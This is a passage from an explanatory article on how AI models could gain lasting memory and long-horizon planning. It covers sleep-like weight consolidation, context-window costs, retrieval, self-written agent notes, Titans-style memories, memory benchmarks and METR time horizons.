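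Other researchers have pursued the same analogy. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland, came out a week before the 2026 version of Google's paper, according to Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep*. *Wake-Sleep Consolidated Learning* (2024) applied a cycle of waking, replay and dreaming to classification tasks, using a short-term store of real examples. Google's method does not need such a store, because the model generates its own practice material.

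The first phase, memory consolidation, begins whenever one of the blocks is due for an update. The software calculates the block's new weights but does not apply them yet. It then sets up two versions of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is the current model, including everything the block has recently learned. The student has the new weights, plus a small extra set of weights, called an expert, in the next slower block. The software trains only this expert until the student behaves like the teacher, and then applies the update. It also clears any experts that the faster block received in earlier sleeps, which frees space for new ones.

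Behrouz and colleagues call this knowledge seeding. The student model is slightly larger than its teacher, whereas in ordinary distillation it is smaller. The expert has the same compact form as a LoRA correction. The older weights in the slower block are frozen, so the new knowledge can't overwrite them.

The student practises in two ways. In the first, it writes text of its own, and the software compares the probability it gave each token with the teacher's. The researchers found that a student trained only like this had the knowledge but made poor use of it. They therefore also gave it the opening of a text by the teacher and rewarded it for a similar continuation:

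reward = γ × (1 if the meaning matches, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ) × (1 − edits ÷ length)

The edits are the token changes needed to turn the student's version into the teacher's. If there are too many, the second term is zero. With γ at 0.5, a 100-token continuation that has the right meaning but needs 20 edits earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

The second phase, dreaming, is a form of self-training. It builds on SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a model using SEAL writes its own training examples about a new text and learns which kinds help it most. In the sleep framework, the model reads a passage and writes several "dreams" about it, while the software switches on a randomly chosen expert as well as the relevant ones to bring in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the dreams that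 would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. A dream earns a reward of 1 if the copy trained on it does better on a test, and 0 otherwise. The model then learns to write more dreams like the successful ones.

The paper describes this as improvement without human supervision, but the reward depends on a test. For a passage of text, the test is a set of questions with known answers, which a chatbot does not have after talking to a customer.

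### Results on facts, puzzles and mathematics

The clearest results come from a test of factual learning. The models learned from Wikipedia passages, either one at a time or 200 together, and then answered questions without access to the text.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the text | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
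| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two levels of memory | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming. Consolidation alone beats ordinary fine-tuning by two to four points, and dreaming adds another 10 to 13. SEAL had a similar self-training step, and the full framework beats it by only two or three points. On the 974 questions about the 200 passages, that is about 29 more correct answers. Removing the random expert lowered the score by 0.9 points in one setting and 1.5 in the other, which is only weak evidence that dreams help by mixing unrelated knowledge.

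On visual puzzles from the ARC reasoning test, the framework scored 80% (32 successes out of 40) and SEAL scored 72.5% (29 out of 40). The researchers tested eight puzzles with five dreams each, after leaving out tasks that the one-billion-parameter model could not solve under standard settings.

Consolidation without dreaming also raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 73.8% to 79.2%. The best rival method reached 76.6%, a difference of less than one problem per attempt on the 30-problem exam. Without the extra expert, the score was still 78.2%, which suggests that the added capacity, the most distinctive part of the design, contributes little here. Mathematics is also an odd test of memory, since the model had no recent experience to preserve.

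The tests closest to continual learning are more encouraging. The models learned to sort customers' requests and encyclopedia entries into up to 150 categories, introduced in stages. Hope with consolidation did best on all three datasets, beating the earlier Hope and elastic weight consolidation, the method Hassabis co-authored in 2016. The team also tested the models on translating two new languages. Each additional stage of consolidation improved the translations, and with three stages the model nearly matched its score for a single language. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model forgot at least one of the two languages.

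### Scale, cost and use in products

These experiments used models with one to eight billion parameters and short sequences. Two languages, 150 categories or 200 passages are a small fraction of what an assistant would encounter in a year of work. None of the tests shows whether hundreds of sleeps would slowly damage an unrelated ability such as programming.

Capacity could become a problem over that time. A block can clear its extra experts once it has passed their contents to a slower block, but the slowest block has nowhere to pass them. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building spare weights into the model from the start and switching them on as needed. These would eventually run out, and the model would then have to either overwrite old experts, which brings back the original problem, or select which ones it could do without. The consolidation phase has no step for judging what is worth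 keeping, although Hassabis considers this essential and the brain appears to do it.

For the same number of training steps, ordinary fine-tuning was four times as computationally efficient as sleep. But it took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores in mathematics, so sleep is more efficient by that measure. These figures exclude dreaming, which takes a lot of compute. For each ARC puzzle, the model generated 60 dreams and discarded 45, and each of the remaining 15 required its own round of training. A service that adapted to each user separately would have to repeat all this work for every user.

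No leading laboratory is known to use the sleep framework or Hope in a released model. The product closest in name is dreaming, a feature for Anthropic's agents that the company announced on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature* says it reads an agent's stored notes and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new set of notes, leaving the old set intact. The feature does not change the model's weights. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) calls it a research preview.

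The feature does address how to choose what to remember, which Google's consolidation phase leaves out. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) notes that an agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what it will need. A later review of many sessions can show which errors recur.

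## Memory beyond long context windows

Anthropic's agents can use their rewritten notes only by reading them back into the context window. A developer can also skip the rewriting and put the whole record in the window, which Hassabis calls "a bit brute force" in the transcript from Versolexis.

The arithmetic supports Hassabis on cost, but the evidence on performance is mixed. None of the memory systems that Asawa and colleagues tested was clearly better than keeping the full history.

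### What attention has to store

When a transformer reads a token, each attention layer calculates three lists of numbers from it: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information would be useful at this point in the text. The key represents what kind of information a token offers, and the value holds the information itself. The layer compares the new token's query, q, with the key, k, of every token so far, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values, v:

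weight on token i = exp(q·kᵢ ÷ √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ ÷ √d)

output = Σ weightᵢ × vᵢ

Here d is the length of each key. Suppose one relevant token has a score (the number inside the exponential) of 4, and every irrelevant token has a score of 0. Among ten irrelevant tokens, the relevant one gets 85% of the weight. Among a thousand, it gets 5%. To get 90% of the weight among a million, it would need a score of about 16. Networks can learn to score relevant tokens further above irrelevant ones, but the gap they need grows with the length of the text.

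Later text does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software calculates them once and keeps them in a cache. For a model with 80 layers and eight key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of dimension 128, storing each number in two bytes, one token takes up

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 330 gigabytes for a million tokens. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters has these dimensions, and its weights take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache for a single million-token conversation would fill more than four of them. All users can share the weights, but each long conversation needs its own cache.

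Hassabis estimated that a million tokens covers about 20 minutes of live video. An assistant that watched an eight-hour working day would take in 24 million tokens. At the same amount of memory per token, its cache would need 7.9 terabytes, about what 98 H100s hold.

Longer text also requires more calculation. For each new token, a model of this size does about 140 billion operations with its weights, however long the text is, plus about 2.6 million attention operations for every token already in the window. Attention takes as many operations as the weights at around 53,000 tokens, and 19 times as many at a million. Doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the attention work needed to read it.

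Engineers have found many ways to reduce the memory and computation that long contexts require. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has 64 query heads that share eight sets of keys and values, which makes its cache eight times smaller than if each head had its own set. In 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, cut the cache by 93% compared with its previous model by storing keys and values in compressed form. Providers also keep the cache between requests so that they do not have to process the same history again. Even with these methods, every token kept adds to the computation needed to process every later token.

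### Accuracy as the window fills

Models can find a single fact in a very long text. In the usual test, researchers insert an unrelated sentence into a set of documents and ask about it. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro passed more than 99% of the time with a million tokens, and in April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found the sentence at every position and every length up to a million tokens.

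Scores drop when the question shares no words with the fact, or when the answer depends on many parts of the text.

| Task | Model | Shorter text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact that shares no words with the question | GPT-4o | 99.3% (under 1,000 tokens) | 69.7% (32,000) |
| Reproduce one of eight near-identical items | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% (up to 128,000) | 26.3% (1 million) |
| Trace links through a network | GPT-4.1 | 61.7% (up to 128,000) | 19.0% (beyond 128,000) |

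The GPT-4o result comes from NoLiMa, a benchmark that Ali Modarressi and colleagues published in February 2025. In one example, a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to recognise the relevant sentence. Of the 13 models tested, 11 scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts.

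In November 2025, Amanda Bertsch and colleagues measured more directly how well models combine facts. Their Oolong benchmark asks for totals and comparisons across a long series of short items, so a model has to classify each item and keep count. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Some of this difficulty comes from small errors adding up, not from the window. A model that judges each item correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting a hundred in a row right.

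These scores can rise quickly. On the test with eight near-identical items, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% at a million tokens in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% in February 2026. The leading models of late 2026 are newer and may score even higher.

The best evidence for Hassabis's complaint comes from giving one model the same text in two ways. In December 2025, Omar Khattab's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology loaded long documents into a programming environment instead of the model's context window. The model wrote code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call copies of itself to read each piece. On a harder version of the Oolong benchmark, which asks about pairs of items, GPT-5 scored less than 0.1% with the whole text in its window and 58% with the new method. Its weights were the same both times, so much of the failure came from having to take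 in all the text at once.

### Retrieval from a store

The most common alternative is to keep documents in a database and bring a few passages into the window when needed. A separate network first converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the closest vectors and adds them to the prompt. Ten passages of 500 tokens each would need 1.6 gigabytes of cache in the example model, compared with 330 gigabytes for a full million-token window.

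How well this works depends heavily on the search method. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests AI agents on difficult research questions using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so that researchers can change only the search method. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a standard keyword search and 70.1%, with fewer searches, using a neural retriever.

In 2025, Orion Weller and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University analysed a mathematical weakness of vector search. If each passage's vector were a single number, all the passages would lie along a line. The two passages closest to any question would always be neighbours, so no question could retrieve the first and last together. Longer vectors allow more combinations, but at any fixed length, some combinations cannot be retrieved once the collection is large enough.

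Weller's team showed the effect with 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Given questions such as who likes quokkas, the best embedding models found fewer than 20% of the right profiles in their top 100 results, although ordinary keyword search did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when the team put 46 of the profiles in its context window. Brute force has an advantage here because a model with everything in its context window doesn't depend on a search to return the right passage.

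Retrieval is also a poor way to answer questions about a whole collection. If a manager asks which complaint has become more common this year, retrieving ten emails won't give the answer, because it depends on all the emails.

### Notes and files that an agent writes

A memory store can also hold what an agent has concluded from its own work. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, was an early example. After each attempt at a task in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, the agent wrote down what had helped or hindered it, and it read these notes before the next attempt. With its weights unchanged, it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reflected on its mistakes, by 23 points on repeated attempts. Notes from old tasks raised its first-attempt score on new ones by 13 points, and updating the notes during the new tasks added another seven.

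Longer experiments have been less encouraging. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it always solved without notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it write general lessons from the puzzles, revising them after each one. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same 19 puzzles had fallen to about 54%. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds.

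A small set of puzzles could give a misleading result by chance, so they repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds, and the model failed in every run on 13 puzzles that it could solve without notes.

They also gave newer models a general-purpose coding agent and let them inspect, revise and delete their notes as they liked:

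| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Notes helped every model at first, but the benefit later shrank or disappeared. Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended with a higher score than it had without notes.

Zhang and colleagues traced the decline to the models' rewriting of their notes. The models grouped puzzles that only looked alike and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. When they saw only a narrow range of tasks, they wrote rules that fitted those examples and little else. The next revision then started from the faulty notes. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new kinds of task displace old ones, because the notes get worse even when the tasks stay the same.

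Keeping the original records avoided much of the damage. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without memory and 73% with the full logs of earlier attempts in its context window. Three methods that turned the logs into lessons scored between 65% and 68%, although one reached 76% when it could learn from the correct answers. On the puzzles, agents that could choose whether to summarise mostly kept their raw records, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise every time. But the records keep growing, so Zhang's team does not consider this a lasting solution. Anthropic's dreaming feature sensibly leaves the old notes intact when it writes new ones.

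Oriol Vinyals, who leads Google's Gemini models with Noam Shazeer and Jeff Dean, still prefers files to training a separate set of weights for each user. In May 2026 he told the interviewer Jacob Effron that memory might be the next paradigm after reasoning, according to the summary in 凤凰网科技's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026). He thought a model should remember its user, their projects and its own past experience, and that a personal knowledge base that works like a file system was a more promising way to do this. He also wanted post-training to teach general skills, such as learning new rules and improving with experience, instead of making a model exceptionally good at mathematics or programming. These preferences fit together because, if training makes a model good at learning from whatever it reads, one set of weights can serve everyone while files hold what is particular to each person.

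Vinyals's view matters because he helps decide how Gemini develops, and it differs in emphasis from Hassabis's interest in sleep-like consolidation. In the same interview, Vinyals called continual learning from real experience the most important piece still missing, so his view doesn't imply that files have solved the problem.

### Compressed and recurrent state

A model can avoid a growing cache altogether by summarising everything it has read in a fixed number of values. Recurrent networks worked this way before transformers, and newer designs have made them much faster to train. In the simplest of these, linear attention, each head keeps one table of numbers, S, and adds to it with every token:

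S ← S + v kᵀ

To look something up, the layer multiplies the table by a query. If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored with it. If two keys have a dot product of 0.2, the query for one also returns a fifth of the other's value. With keys of 128 numbers, at most 128 can be at right angles, so once the table holds 128 such keys, each new entry must interfere with some of the old ones.

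In a model with 80 layers and eight such tables per layer, the whole state takes up 21 megabytes, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a billion. The ordinary cache fills that much space after 64 tokens. Newer versions make better use of the table by first reading out what it already holds for a key and storing only the correction:

S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

Here β, between 0 and 1, sets how fully the new value replaces the old. This lets the model update a fact that has changed, but it does not make the table bigger. A fixed number of bits can't reproduce an arbitrarily long text, and the model has to select what to keep before it receives a question. In 2024 Samy Jelassi and colleagues at Harvard found that transformers were much better than models with a fixed state at copying long strings and looking up entries in a list. The first version of Hope, described in the previous section,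 also had trouble finding one entry among many.

Developers have therefore combined the two designs. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, has three layers with a fixed state for every layer of full attention. This cuts the cache by up to 75%, and at a million tokens the model writes up to six times as fast. In Moonshot's comparisons, it outperformed a full-attention model with the same training. The remaining attention layers still store data for every token, so in the 330-gigabyte example, a 75% cut would leave 82 gigabytes, just over the capacity of one H100.

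### Titans and other memories that learn while running

The state can also be a small neural network that keeps training as the model reads. Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni at Google Research introduced such a design, Titans, at the end of 2024. Ordinary attention handles the current stretch of text. Alongside it, a memory network M learns to produce the right value for each key, using updates of this form:

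surprise ← η × surprise − θ × slope of ‖M(k) − v‖²

M ← (1 − α) × M + surprise

The slope is steep when the memory's prediction is far from the true value, so unexpected information changes the memory more. Suppose M is a single weight, k is 1, v is 4 and θ is 0.1, with no surprise carried over from earlier tokens and no fading. The update raises the weight by 0.8 if it starts at 0, but by only 0.04 if it starts at 3.8. The factor η carries some surprise over to the following tokens, because the details of an important event often come just after it begins. The factor α makes old content fade. At a constant α of 0.01, half of it would be gone after 69 tokens, so the model learns to adjust α and the other factors to the text.

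Titans handled windows of more than two million tokens. On BABILong, which scatters facts through long books and asks questions that depend on several of them, a small version beat much larger models, including GPT-4. But the researchers had trained it on that type of question, while GPT-4 was only given a prompt. Gavriel Di Nepi, Federico Siciliano and Fabrizio Silvestri rebuilt the system in 2025 and found that the memory module consistently improved on attention alone. Titans as a whole did not always beat established models, because it has to cut the text into chunks.

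Atlas, Google's successor to Titans, fits each memory update to a stretch of recent tokens instead of just the latest one. In December 2025, a group including researchers from Stanford and Nvidia took the idea further with a three-billion-parameter model that updates some of its own layers by ordinary next-token training as it reads. Its predictions improved with longer texts as much as a full-attention model's did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens, but it was far worse at finding one planted fact. Like any compressed memory, it kept the gist of a text and lost details whose importance was not yet apparent when it read them.

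These memories normally start over with each new text. A company could save one for each user, but nobody could read its contents, and removing one error would be much harder than deleting a line from a file. Google has not said that Gemini uses Titans.

### Whether agents reuse earlier episodes

Retrieving an old conversation is easier for an AI system than getting better at a job. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many benchmarks test access to past information by giving the system a finished history and questions about it. To measure learning, a benchmark has to provide feedback during the test and check whether the system's later work improves.

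Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, argued that the order and choice of tasks matter as well. If the tasks in a series are barely related, even a perfect memory can't help. They therefore built "compositional streams", designed so that later tasks can use solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. For example, a programming agent might write a function that puts dates into a standard form, and later need it to merge two calendars. For comparison, they also ran "naive streams", which don't guarantee any such connection.

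They tested several existing memory methods and one of their own, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out experiences that look unreliable. The baseline is ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting and has no memory of earlier tasks. The table shows average accuracy on the programming tasks, with figures from *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results.

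| Method | Compositional stream | Naive stream |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, without memory | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| MemProbe | 66.7% | 43.1% |
| ExpRAG | 62.5% | 39.6% |
| ReMem | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| DC-RS | 48.6% | 35.4% |
| LangMem | 44.4% | 39.6% |
| Mem0 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| AWM | 39.6% | 44.5% |

When earlier tasks were useful, the best memory method scored almost 22 points higher than the agent without memory. ExpRAG, which retrieves records of similar past tasks, gained nearly as much, so elaborate processing was not essential. Three of the seven methods did no better than the agent without memory, even though the earlier tasks contained the answers they needed.

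In the naive stream, every memory method scored below the baseline. Several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the overall pattern suggests that irrelevant memories hurt performance somewhat, so an agent that can't tell when its experience applies may do better without memory.

Results on the other tasks also depended on the stream. On research questions, MemProbe reached 90% in the compositional stream, while the best score in the naive stream was 55%, according to Wizwand's *SOTA Complex Task Solving benchmarks and papers with code*. In the ScienceWorld simulation, no method in Wizwand's *Agent task performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Block Stream* had a higher success rate than ReAct's 64.4% on a first attempt, and MemProbe scored 60%. Going through the programming tasks a second time didn't help either. Shu and colleagues' own system scored 64.6%, slightly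 less than on its first pass.

In *ContinualSkillBench*, agents worked through 100 connected tasks of increasing difficulty in each of five fields. Doing the tasks in sequence usually improved performance, but the gain varied widely by model and field. Real work probably lies between Shu's two streams. A programmer who spends years on one system reuses much more than someone who answers unrelated questions all day.

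### Memory in released assistants

Released assistants still remember mainly by putting saved text back into the context window. Since April 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations as well as a list of saved facts, and Claude and Gemini gained similar features later that year. Users can usually see or delete at least some of what the assistant has saved.

Programming agents have more elaborate memory systems. *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog about OpenAI's Codex, recommends three layers of memory, two of which need human input. The first is a file of project instructions, which people should review every quarter. The second is a set of notes that Codex can write automatically, to be kept for 90 days. The third is compaction, in which the agent summarises its own history when the context window fills up.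 Codex keeps this summary short by default, so the post advises users to specify which kinds of knowledge it must preserve, such as how the parts of a program fit together.

With these features, an assistant can remember that a user is a vegetarian, which database a company uses, or why a team rejected a design last month. None of the three companies has announced an assistant that adjusts its weights to each user. If a lawyer corrects 300 drafts, the assistant can save the rules it can put into words, but the corrections do not otherwise improve its drafting. Companies may use some conversations to train later models, and any improvement reaches all users months later.

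### Whether external memory could replace weight updates

The strongest case for external memory starts from how much models can already learn from text in their context. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and example sentences for Kalamang, the Indonesian language mentioned in the previous section. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Because this required no training, there was no risk of erasing what the model already knew.

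Models can also use what they read more flexibly than what they learn by further training. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models often failed to reverse a relationship or draw a simple conclusion from facts they had been fine-tuned on, but succeeded when the same facts were in the context window. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with fixed weights and a memory it can read and write could, in principle, carry out any computation that a computer can. Better models make better use of the same files, so every new release improves the memory system without anyone rebuilding it.

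Supporters of weight updates can reply that Schuurmans's proof does not address speed, and that much of what experts know is never written down. Henry Molaison, a patient who could form no new memories of events, learned to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he believed he had never tried it. His brain had stored the skill outside his memory of events. Notes about mirror drawing would not have given him that skill, and an AI may face a similar limit in work that depends on thousands of small judgements.

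Discoveries are also difficult with external memory, because a model can connect two ideas only if both are in its context window or its weights. Ten thousand notes form about 50 million possible pairs, and a search for notes that resemble the current question will rarely find the one that makes a surprising connection. Training can combine many experiences into weight changes that affect every later answer without a search. The decay that Zhang and colleagues measured is also a problem for file systems, since one that lasts for years will have to summarise at some point.

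In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) work on learning during deployment, where an agent gets only one attempt at each situation. Mixed designs may be more practical. *UniMem* (2026), for example, keeps rare tasks in a searchable store and trains a separate block of parameters for a pattern only when it recurs. With 100 tasks and a three-billion-parameter model, it gave exactly the right answer 47.6% of the time, against 40.5% for TokMem, which compresses each task into a single token.

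The evidence currently favours external memory for facts, preferences and solutions that an agent can reuse with little change, but it is much weaker for skills. The large gains in AGENTCL came when the earlier work was a component of the later task, and disappeared otherwise. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) sets a harder test, in which an agent carries out a series of machine-learning research projects and researchers measure whether its experience changes where it starts, what it explores and how well it finishes. To settle the dispute, someone would have to give two copies of a leading model the same months of work, let one keep files and train the other's weights, and then test both on problems that the saved files don't answer.

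## Planning over long periods

An agent that remembers all its past work still has to decide what to do next. In the transcript from Versolexis, Hassabis says current systems are poor at planning "many years into the future, which we can do with our minds".

An AI system can fail at a long project because it cannot reason through a hard problem, makes a mistake somewhere in a long series of steps, or chooses poor goals and subgoals. People tend to call all of these planning failures, but AI has improved much faster at avoiding some than others.

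### Reasoning through a hard problem

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, because every token passes through the same number of layers. If a problem needs more steps than those layers can carry out, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave a 540-billion-parameter model a prompt containing examples with the intermediate steps written out. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%.

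Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. The model writes many long chains of thought for each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. The model succeeds more often when it tests a result, notices an error and tries another approach, so it picks up these habits without anyone demonstrating them. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that such training had raised one model's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 15.6% to 71%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

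Taking the most common of many answers is a simple kind of search. Hassabis described a more systematic kind in a February 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the transcript of which is also titled *Demis Hassabis*. He said DeepMind was working on "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms" that would sit on top of a large model and use it to make concrete plans. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

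AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before choosing a move, the program explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest score:

score = average forecast so far + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has an average forecast of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 and 80 tries, so it scores 0.57. Move B has an average forecast of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and only 15 tries, so it scores 0.64. The program explores B next because it has tried B less often.

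When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there. After hundreds or thousands of these explorations, the program plays the move it visited most. The network is then trained to predict how often the search visited each move and who won the game, so the next search starts from better estimates.

Hassabis told Patel that a traditional chess program may look at millions of possibilities for each move, AlphaZero at tens of thousands, and a human champion at a few hundred. A player who understands the game better can search less, and Hassabis expected the same of language models.

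Tree search has been hard to apply to language. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, which gives roughly 43,000 sequences of three moves. A language model chooses each token from a list of 100,000 or more, which gives at least 10^15 sequences of three tokens. DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its reasoning model but gave it up, partly because of the number of possibilities and partly because it could not train a network to judge unfinished reasoning reliably. Hassabis also acknowledged to Patel that the right reward is much harder to define for real-world problems than for games, which have a winner.

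Google DeepMind got around these obstacles in mathematics. Its AlphaProof system searches over steps in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, which gives the search a clear test of success. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. A year later, a version of Gemini solved five of six in ordinary language by exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel. Hassabis's proposal worked well where a program could check the result. Elsewhere, models have learned to do much of the searching within their own chains of thought.

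The clearest measure of progress in reasoning is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it filled 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported checks that also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

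Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis after mathematicians had worked on it for 167 years, so it is no longer plausible that AI systems cannot sustain a difficult line of reasoning. A proof of this length is also an example of planning, because it requires a deep hierarchy of intermediate results. The conditions for planning were the best possible, since a computer can confirm each result before anything else depends on it. But Riemann set the goal, and Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

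### How errors add up

A system that reasons well can still fail at a long task through small mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps that gives even odds is therefore

n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
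| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that cuts its error rate by 90% can do tasks about ten times as long. A small improvement on a short test can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can handle.

Fixing a mistake improves an agent's reliability as much as avoiding it. An agent that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine out of ten of its errors is 99.9% reliable. The Lean proof is an extreme case. With one undetected error per million lines, a proof of 17 million lines would have about a one in 24 million chance of being entirely correct. The computer's checks made such a proof possible by catching each faulty step before it could invalidate the rest.

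Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning in 2025. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers, then a long series of words, and asked for a running total of the matching numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but the models still became less accurate as it went on. Their accuracy fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps, because seeing their own errors made the models more likely to make new ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. GPT-5 could carry out over 1,000 steps in a single response, and Claude Sonnet 4 could carry out 432.

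### METR's time horizons

Counting steps works for running totals, but a real task has no natural number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

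chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of ten-hour tasks and 99% of 24-minute tasks. These lengths measure how long the tasks take people, and the agent usually works several times faster.

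An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, which the curve can obscure. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused all the failures, nearly every task would have had mixed results. Compounding errors therefore explain only some of the failures, because many tasks contain something the model cannot do at all.

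Horizons have grown quickly. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In January, she had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

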